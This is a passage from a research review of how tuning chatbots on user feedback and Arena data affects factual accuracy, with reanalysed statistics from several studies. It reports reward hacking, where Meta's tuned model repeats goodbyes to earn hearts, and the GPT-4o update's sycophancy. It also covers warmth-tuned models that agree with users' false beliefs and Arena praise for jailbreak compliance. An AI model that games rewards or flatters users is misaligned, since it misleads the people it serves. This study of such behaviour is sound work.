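In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied the more familiar kind of preference tuning to user reactions. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to sort follow-up messages in WildChat into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Dropping the neutral ones left 186,000 rated answers. Their reward model predicts how likely an answer is to reach each of the four remaining levels, and the reward is the expected level, from 1 to 4.

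They used the reward model to tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an online form of DPO, on 20,000 prompts from another dataset. Llama generated eight new answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a training pair. For comparison, they did the same with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on conventional preference pairs. The table shows scores in percent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
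|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 48.0 | 83.6 | 33.1 | 55.7 |
| Tuned with user reactions | 48.9 | 87.9 | 41.3 | 63.5 |
| Tuned with ArmoRM | 50.3 | 86.7 | 37.9 | 57.7 |

The model tuned on user reactions gained 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro, and the model tuned with ArmoRM scored another 1.4 points higher. Assuming the full question set was used, the 0.9-point gain is statistically significant if fewer than a quarter of the answers changed, and the 1.4-point gap is significant even without comparing the two models question by question. But the model tuned on user reactions scored higher than the ArmoRM one on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where AI judges compare answers.

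This would make sense if users react more to the form of an answer than to its facts. But the two reward models also differ in their underlying language models and training objectives, and again there was only one run of each, so the source of the preferences may not explain the difference between them.

Peng and colleagues also provide rare evidence on overfitting to users. They built training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. Reward models trained on the set with more users consistently did better on RM-Bench, a test of choosing between two answers. Since the test pairs do not come from WildChat's users, this suggests that judgements learned from fewer users carry over less well to other material.

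### Fine-tuning on Chatbot Arena data

The strongest claim that user data narrows a model comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site's leaderboard, and they disclose this. The paper mainly criticises how the site ranks models, but one experiment tests how Arena data affects a model.

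The experiment compared three fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model that differed only in their mix of training data. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, multilingual, maths and coding examples. Each version trained for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step. Each was then scored by its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from the Arena site, with GPT-4o as judge.

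| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning, so it shows the effect of training on Arena visitors' requests and gives only indirect evidence about training on their votes.

The gain on Arena-Hard is large and not due to chance. In the main text, Singh and colleagues write that the MMLU score declined slightly, and suggest that leaderboard gains may reflect overfitting to a narrow test. In an appendix, however, they call the three MMLU scores very similar.

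If the evaluation used all 14,042 questions, the 2.1-point drop with 30% Arena data has a z of about 3.7 in an unpaired test, well beyond sampling error. The 0.6-point drop with 70% has a z of only about 1.1. A paired test would find that smaller drop significant if fewer than about 13% of the answers differed, but the total scores don't show how many did.

The model with the most Arena data scored 65.9%, higher than the 64.4% of the model with less. Sampling error would not normally produce a difference that large (z ≈ 2.6). This result counts against the overfitting reading, because if Arena data eroded general knowledge, more of it should do more harm. An unlucky training run at 30% would explain the pattern at least as well. If repeated runs typically varied by one point, a gap of 2.1 points between two of them would not be unusual. Each mixture was trained only once, so this explanation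 can't be checked.

The total amount of training was fixed, so every Arena example replaced one from Cohere's own collection. Even a clear fall in a model's MMLU score could therefore come from training on fewer maths problems rather than from the Arena data itself.

MMLU is also a poor test of overfitting to users. It mostly measures knowledge from pre-training, which a short round of fine-tuning on conversations is unlikely to increase, so the model may have become better at helping everyone even though its score didn't rise. A better test would use open-ended requests from people who don't visit the Arena. If the 49.9% model beat the 23.5% model by a similar margin on those requests, the overfitting explanation would be wrong.

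### Who asks, and how often prompts recur

Arena visitors probably differ from other users. Singh and colleagues report that software developers are overrepresented among them and that puzzles and maths problems are common. A released sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also cuts off prompts at 12,000 characters, which excludes work on long documents.

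The users also change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model tuned to one year's users may suit the next year's less well, and Arena-Hard would not show this because its prompts are in English.

Visitors also repeat their own and each other's prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing exact and near duplicates within each month shrank the data by about 20% on average. The overlap between months was smaller, with 7.3% of December's prompts appearing again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

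A company with last month's prompts therefore has an advantage on next month's, but memorising them would help only a little. If the model that won 23.5% of comparisons won on all of the 9% of prompts that recur, its win rate would rise by about 7 points. The model trained with 70% Arena data gained 26 points. If prompts recur at a similar rate in Arena-Hard, most of that gain must come from learning what kinds of request to expect and what kinds of answer do well.

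### Llama 4 on the Arena

A company can fit a model to Arena voters without training on their votes, by testing many versions and keeping the one the voters like best. Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models who had trained them, and identified 27 private versions that Meta was testing on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

The highest score among several versions of a model reflects luck as well as quality. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. If 27 identical models received 3,000 votes each, the highest score would on average be about 13 points above their true level. If the versions differ, picking the top scorer also favours whatever voters enjoy.

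In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the released model ranked around thirtieth when Arena added it. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

Meta adapted a version of Maverick to one group of voters, but this does not show whether the adaptation changed the model's factual knowledge. Outsiders could not compare the two versions' scores on MMLU-Pro or SimpleQA because Meta did not release the conversational version.

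The leaderboard's operators rejected much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, saying that they publish scores only for models that companies release and that the simulations of private testing were flawed. These objections concern the fairness of the rankings and do not affect the strengths or weaknesses of the fine-tuning experiment.

### How much logged feedback can teach

Whether user feedback could improve a model's factual answers depends on what the feedback contains, and researchers disagree on how common it is. Jin and colleagues classed about 36% of WildChat messages after the first as renewed attempts with feedback. Peng and colleagues found explicit feedback in only 18% of follow-ups. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena and found explicit feedback in more than half of the later messages.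 Much of the disagreement must come from different definitions, such as whether a request for more detail counts as a complaint.

Liu and colleagues, the main sceptics, took prompts whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the prompt alone or from the prompt, the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 examples of each kind. If complaints contain useful information, the answers written using them should make better training data. The table shows their results with WildChat. GPT-4 graded the answers in both tests, on different scales, and higher scores are better.

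| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts with complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Prompts with complaints, revised answers | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. Both results are averages over five training runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. They did not use any factual question sets.

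Some of the noise probably came from the labelling rather than the users. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find complaints. When they checked its labels against the hand-labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and it had missed almost two thirds of the actual feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is good and the evaluation is at fault. They made four flawed versions of each of 500 strong answers to difficult prompts. Errors included replacing a name or number with a wrong one and deleting a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from erasing every account. A model then revised the answers, with or without a simulated user message explaining the problem. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from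 public logs. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

| Model revising the answer | Planted errors, no feedback | Planted errors, feedback | Real complaints, no feedback | Real complaints, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

Even a message saying only that something was wrong raised the success rate on planted errors by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

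Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. For real complaints, it chose the fixed answer in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and in 54% when Qwen had. It seemed to overlook the correction and reward improvements in style. Models were also worse at judging errors they could not correct on their own.

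The figures for real complaints need some caution. A revision counted as "fixed" if a model that had read the complaint judged that it did what the user wanted. If the user was mistaken, an answer that ignored the complaint may have been better. In a check of 63 of these verdicts, human judgments matched the model's only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement.

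The planted errors give more convincing evidence because the right answer is known and the same check gave a kappa of 0.81. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of the 205 planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only with feedback. The other cases include ties, so the judge did not necessarily prefer the wrong answer in all of them.

This blind spot accounts for part of what Liu and colleagues found. When their reward model was given only the original Arena prompt, it scored the revised answer above the new one 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. But a judge with this blind spot is more likely to hide a gain than to create a large loss, and Mistral's WildBench score was 20 points lower when it was trained on revised answers than on new ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so their results show that feedback helps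 to fix a particular answer, not that training on it improves answers to other questions.

Jin and colleagues found that quality filters were essential. They kept a rewritten answer only if a reward model scored it at least as high as the original. If reward models miss factual corrections as Gemini did, this filter will discard some of the most valuable rewrites. A fixed question set avoids this problem because it compares answers with a key, so it is a useful check on experiments that otherwise depend on AI judges.

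Much of the feedback has no bearing on facts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the real complaints, and it classified just under half as applying to anyone who asked the same question. The others were personal, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. Training a general model on those would fit it to the preferences of the people who happened to complain.

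Training on praise can also reward unsafe answers. Liu and colleagues noticed that many of the Arena prompts followed by praise were attempts to make the model break its rules, with users thanking it for complying. This may be related to the sharp drop in safety scores that Ivison and colleagues saw after training on Arena votes. In WildChat, Peng and colleagues found users complaining about justified refusals, and they corrected 572 of about 186,000 labels for this reason. Without those corrections, their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

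## Live tests in deployed products

In a live test, also called an A/B test, a company randomly assigns a product's users to different versions of a model and compares how they behave. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck comes from the model. Meta and OpenAI have both described live tests of models tuned partly on user feedback. Users responded well to the tuned models, but neither company published factual scores for them. Another Meta chatbot has the fullest record of factual scores from a live product. Its MMLU scores held steady while engagement rose, but its developers had added training data specifically to keep those scores up.

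### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tuned a model for Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, on Love reactions, the hearts users can give a reply by pressing and holding it. Users give one to about 0.1% of the model's messages, mostly when chatting for company, asking for recommendations or getting help with personal writing. The heart is often a friendly way to end the conversation.

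Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, though on average only 0.1% of replies got one. The same increase for thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs down with 7% lower odds. This doesn't show that earning hearts keeps users, because people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

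To predict whether a reply would receive a heart, they trained a reward model on a million examples, each containing a reply and up to ten preceding turns of the conversation. A tenth of the replies had received a heart. On later conversations, the reward model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without in about 85% of comparisons.

That figure probably overstates how well the reward model judges answers, because the two replies come from different conversations. The model could do well just by recognising the kind of conversation in which people give hearts. Han and colleagues checked whether such unpaired data is good enough by breaking up pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a public dataset, and preference accuracy fell by only 3%. But they kept one answer from each pair at random, so their data lacked the strong link between a conversation's topic and its label that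 exists on Meta AI.

The reward model predicted live results well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of Meta's model on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions in past live tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions to raise this score, and a measure can become less reliable once a model is trained on it.

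### The live test

Han and colleagues then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward based on annotated preferences, weighted 0.7, and a safety reward, weighted 0.3. They differed only in the weight on the Love reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of adding user feedback to ordinary preference tuning. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

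| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

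The aggressive version's 28% gain in Love reactions is convincing, but the moderate version's 9.7% gain is borderline, with a p-value of 0.034 and a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and a user who likes giving Love reactions may give many. If this raised the variance by 17%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be significant. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

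Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because reward scores have no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual scale, where the difference between two answers' rewards gives the chance that a rater prefers one to the other, raters would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56%. That is a real but modest loss, and only a predicted one, since a reward model produced the scores and no person rated the answers.

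The tuning mainly changed the model's tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by no more than 2%. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where there is often no fact to get right.

The model also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. In one conversation, the aggressive version answered four messages of gibberish with four goodbyes, then said goodbye again when the user typed "ok". This is reward hacking, because ending a conversation early earns hearts without helping anyone. Han and colleagues saw such repetition only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version also used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both versions asked about half as many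 follow-up questions as the baseline.

Goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts, though. If replies with "bye" earn hearts at twice the average rate, the extra goodbyes in the aggressive version would raise the total by about 2%. The warmer tone probably accounts for much more of the gain.

### Hearts and factual accuracy

Some users do seem to reward accuracy. Han and colleagues found that replies that had received hearts included factual answers that users perceived as correct. But they found the reward model "poor at discriminating" factual from non-factual replies and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

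In the invented example earlier, a reward model that detected only warmth made the tuned model less accurate. Meta's model did not necessarily lose accuracy too. Its helpfulness reward may have favoured correct answers, and cheerful replies may be as accurate as neutral ones.

Han and colleagues advise developers to check factuality separately before releasing a model, but they report no such check for their own three versions. The paper has no results from MMLU, TruthfulQA or any other fixed factual question set. Meta may have run such tests without publishing the results. The helpfulness reward is a poor substitute for these tests because it could fall when a model asks fewer useful questions, even if its facts are just as accurate.

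### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail. The update had added fresher data, changes to memory, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

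OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. Meta's experiment is better evidence on this point because it varied only the weight on the Love reward.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new model's behaviour:

- Its offline tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
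- In a small live test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use.
- Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said that this one felt slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It decided that users' positive reaction outweighed the experts' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

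The live test was also a weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to earn more of them in a live test, whether or not its answers have improved. Meta's test has the same limitation. The extra hearts show that the training worked as intended, but not whether users were better off.

On the evening of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

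OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to testing by hand, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of each update. It would also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the live test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an imperfect measure or a tester's judgement. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, so an increase in factual errors might not have stopped the April update's release.

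### The missing scores

Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the April version's score on a factual question set. On the day of the release, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the company was not sharing updated benchmarks because the improvements were hard to quantify. OpenAI claimed better skills in science and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved the model's intelligence but admitted that it "glazes too much" (flatters excessively). The good results in offline tests make a large drop in general ability unlikely, but they don't rule out a loss of a few points on factual questions.

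Outside testers had little chance to check the April version of GPT-4o, which at launch was available only in ChatGPT and was gone within a week. OpenAI had released the previous update, in March, through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI enhances GPT-4o with improved instruction following and more* reported that Artificial Analysis had rated the March version above Claude Sonnet 3.7. Later results for "GPT-4o" come from other versions. Those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), for example, are for the August version. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month.

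Even if someone had tested the April version in ChatGPT on a fixed question set, the score would have been hard to interpret. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models through both the API and the ordinary chat window. Scores averaged 3.4 points lower in the chat window. The nine benchmarks included MMLU and TruthfulQA, but also tests of social bias and sycophancy, so the average doesn't measure factual accuracy alone.

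Wang and colleagues turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude, so search can't explain the gap between the chat window and the API for those two products. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests barely reduced the gap. They could not confirm that the chat window and the API used exactly the same model, and a difference in models might account for some of the gap.

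Comparing the April version in ChatGPT with the March version in the API could therefore have shown a loss of several points even if the model's knowledge had not changed. The gap between ChatGPT and the API also matters to a developer who tests only through the API. Steady API scores after tuning are good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about the product people use.

### A live product with knowledge scores

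Meta has published knowledge scores for one live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. After the launch, Meta tested each new version live for a week, usually sending 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one.

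They aimed to increase engagement, which they measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly the average user engages with the product, and depth is the amount of engagement among users who engage at all. The table shows how each changed in the live tests, with scores in percent.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 83.2 | 42.0 |
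| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 83.1 | 42.0 |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 84.1 | 46.0 |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 85.2 | 44.6 |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 85.1 | 43.8 |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 84.9 | 44.4 |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 84.5 | 44.2 |

MMLU scores rose by 1.3 points from V8 to V14. If the researchers used the full question set, z is about 3 even without pairing the scores by question, so the rise is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so all the changes in its scores could be due to chance. The Llama 70B model listed as the baseline scored 83.6% on MMLU, so V14 did at least as well as the model it came from.

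V7, the last version before the launch, scored only 79.5% on MMLU, 4.1 points below the Llama model, a gap far larger than sampling error. V8 scored 3.7 points higher than V7. A change in the training data or the starting model seems the most likely reason, since V8 came out only three weeks after the launch.

Nie and colleagues mixed Llama's own training examples into their data to keep benchmark scores competitive, and adjusted the proportions carefully. The steady scores after the launch therefore show that a developer can protect factual scores while pursuing engagement, but not whether tuning on user feedback would have lowered them without that protection.

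The other reason is that user feedback played a small part. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies to prompts from both users and internal testers. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation, but used them only to help select replies for supervised fine-tuning. They decided that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, because the tuned model could exploit several biases:

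- Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- They often skip the button after a useful clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over questions.
- The share of positive reactions varies greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by identifying the use instead of judging the reply.
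- The reward model may respond to a user's good mood earlier in the conversation instead of the quality of the latest reply.

The bias towards endings matches the goodbyes in Meta AI. Han and colleagues' reward model could have taken a shortcut by relying on the differences between uses.

### When MMLU missed the overfitting

The reward model scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, a drop just large enough to be significant. Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had overfitted to the user conversations on which the reward model was trained, and so had learned to raise its reward model score more than to satisfy users.

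The MMLU score only went from 85.2% to 85.1%, so MMLU alone would not have revealed a problem with V12. Even if 20% of the answers had changed between right and wrong, the 90% interval for the change would exclude a one-point fall.

After V12, Nie and colleagues set a limit of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal. They write that later versions stayed within this limit, but in their results V14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts. V14 also had the largest gain in breadth of any version. The gap between the win rates on user and internal prompts, which was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, seems a better warning sign than the win rate alone.

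A reward model fitted to one period's data can also be of little use a few months later. One trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 correctly predicted only 50% to 51% of later comparisons made during live chats with the characters, about chance level, and 56% to 58% of those made with fixed conversation histories. The later comparisons involved newer models and different conversations, so the annotators' tastes may not have changed.

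The programming results are less reassuring than the MMLU results. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the score fell from 70.0% for V8 to 55.8% for V14. Both scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with a set of 500 problems, and a 14-point fall on that many problems is well beyond chance. On HumanEval, another programming set, both versions scored 76.2%. A general loss of programming skill should have lowered the HumanEval score too, so V14 may have changed how it presents its answers to MBPP. As in the early work on the alignment tax, the largest loss was not on factual questions.

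### Factual checks on Grok 4.1

xAI has also reported factual results alongside a live test. Its *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a two-week blind trial in which users preferred the new model's answers to the previous model's 64.78% of the time. According to VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web*, the hallucination rate dropped from 12.09% to 4.22%, and the error rate on FActScore, a set of 500 questions asking for people's biographies, dropped from 9.89% to 2.97%.

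These results show that a model can become both more popular and more accurate, but not that tuning on user feedback caused the improvement. xAI used AI judges to reward style and personality, and it trained Grok 4.1 specifically to make fewer factual errors. Both models could search the web during the factual tests, so their scores depend on how well they used search as well as on the facts they learned in training. The earlier model in these tests was Grok 4 Fast, and xAI does not say whether users compared Grok 4.1 with the same model.

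xAI's hallucination test is still a useful addition to a fixed question set. xAI sampled real questions from its users and measured the share of individual claims in the answers that contained errors. This kind of test could detect when a model keeps its MMLU score but makes more mistakes on the questions its users ask.

### What live tests can detect

A live test is the most direct way to find out how people respond to a model, and the results can contradict the developer's expectations. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulated conversations, describes a company that used DPO to train its chatbots on synthetic examples of conversations with problems. The company wanted to make such problems rarer, but they became more common in the live test.

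Factual errors are much harder to detect this way because users often don't notice them and rarely press a button when they do. Suppose users notice 10% of errors and give a thumbs down to 1% of those, and that 0.1% of all replies get a thumbs down for any reason. If tuning makes one more reply in every hundred wrong, a million replies will contain 10,000 extra errors, of which users will notice 1,000 and give a thumbs down to 10. That would raise the number of thumbs down from about 1,000 to 1,010, while chance alone typically makes two equally good versions differ by about 45. To detect the extra errors 80% of the time, the company would need about 157 million replies from each version.

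These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company could run a live test with a million prompts per version, as Meta did, and learn almost nothing about a one-point loss of accuracy. The test would detect a loss sooner if users noticed it more easily or if it were concentrated in a subject they know well.

Checking answers directly takes far fewer of them. If a model is right about 90% of the time, a company could detect a one-point change by checking about 14,100 answers from each version. Giving both versions the same logged questions would allow a paired comparison, which would need only about 7,800 questions if 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The checking would be expensive because logged questions don't come with an answer key. MMLU-Pro does, and running it on both versions would let the company detect a one-point loss in general knowledge for a small fraction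 of the cost of a live test.

Live tests are also usually too short to show what happens when people rely on a model for months. A week-long test can count hearts and return visits, but someone who follows bad medical or financial advice may not discover the mistake until much later. The thumbs up they gave at the time will still count in the model's favour.

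## Tests that add a user's mood or mistaken belief

MMLU questions include nothing about the user, but people asking a chatbot a question often add what they think the answer is or how they feel. A tuned model can keep its score on bare questions and still give these people more wrong answers. In the main experiment on this, training five models to sound warmer raised their average error rate by 7 percentage points on bare free-answer questions, and by 15 points when the user sounded sad and suggested a wrong answer. Three of the five models had MMLU scores that stayed level or went up.

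### One question, three versions

A made-up example shows how tuning on approval could do this. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers only "Canberra" or "Sydney". People who ask the bare question don't know which is right, so they approve of both equally often. People who say they think it's Sydney approve of "Sydney" 10 percentage points more often than "Canberra", and those who are also having a bad week approve of it 15 points more often. Suppose also that training reaches the exact optimum described earlier, with β = 0.1.

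| The user's message | "Canberra" before tuning | Extra approval for "Sydney" | "Canberra" after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney. | 80% | 10 points | 60% |
| I've had an awful week. What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney. | 80% | 15 points | 47% |

The formula multiplies the weight of "Sydney" by exp(1), or 2.7, in the second row and by exp(1.5), or 4.5, in the third. A test that scores the model's most likely answer would mark it right in the first two rows and wrong in the third. The model has not lost the fact, because it still names Canberra 90% of the time when asked the bare question. That question contains no belief to agree with, so the reward does not favor changing the answer. A fixed set of bare questions would show no change, whatever its size.

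Real training is less tidy, because an update made for one kind of message also shifts the answers to others.

### Training five models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in the tone of a close and supportive friend without changing the facts, and checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then trained five models on the warm replies with supervised fine-tuning and tested each after two passes through the data.

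The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The MedQA questions, which come from medical exams, were reworded to be about a relative of the user. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it matched the accepted one.

Each question came in 18 versions. In nine, the user expressed happiness, sadness or anger; treated the model as a friend, a superior or a subordinate; described high or low stakes; or added nothing. The other nine were the same, except that the user also revealed a mistaken belief about the answer, for example by mentioning that they had told it to friends.

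*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives results for each model. The table shows error rates before and after warmth training for four of the versions, followed by MMLU scores, all in percent.

| Model | Bare question | False belief | Sadness | Both | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
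| Llama 8B | 29.3 → 29.5 | 33.3 → 38.5 | 28.9 → 41.9 | 33.6 → 48.6 | 63.8 → 55.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0 → 32.1 | 24.4 → 37.8 | 18.3 → 27.5 | 25.5 → 39.4 | 70.5 → 70.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 17.3 → 27.0 | 21.1 → 34.3 | 18.4 → 39.3 | 23.2 → 50.7 | 81.7 → 82.9 |
| Llama 70B | 21.5 → 26.3 | 28.3 → 32.7 | 21.5 → 32.9 | 28.1 → 38.3 | 83.4 → 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2 → 12.2 | 10.6 → 17.4 | 9.3 → 11.6 | 10.8 → 17.7 | 84.3 → 82.2 |
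| Average | 18.7 → 25.4 | 23.5 → 32.1 | 19.3 → 30.6 | 24.2 → 38.9 | 76.7 → 74.8 |

The journal version also estimates the effects with a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tasks. By that estimate, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points on questions with nothing added, by 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and by 5.2 points when the user deferred to the model. Happiness, anger and closeness did not significantly change the increase. Across all the versions with a false belief, the increase was 11 points.

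Both versions of the paper summarise the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, but that range poorly describes the bare questions, where the increase ran from almost nothing in Llama 8B to 15.1 points in Mistral-Small. Averaged over the four tasks, the increase reached 10 points in about a third of the combinations of model and question version. The largest average increase was 27.5 points, for Qwen on questions with sadness and a false belief added. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) called the warm models "up to 30% less accurate", which confuses percentage points with percentages. Qwen's share of correct answers on those questions fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a relative loss of 36%.

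The effect of a user's sadness also depends on the model. It made the harm from warmth training much greater in Qwen and the two Llama models, but smaller in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A user's false belief had a more consistent effect. Averaged over the nine versions of each question, it increased the harm in all five models, though it did so in only three when it was the only remark added.

### MMLU pointed to the wrong models

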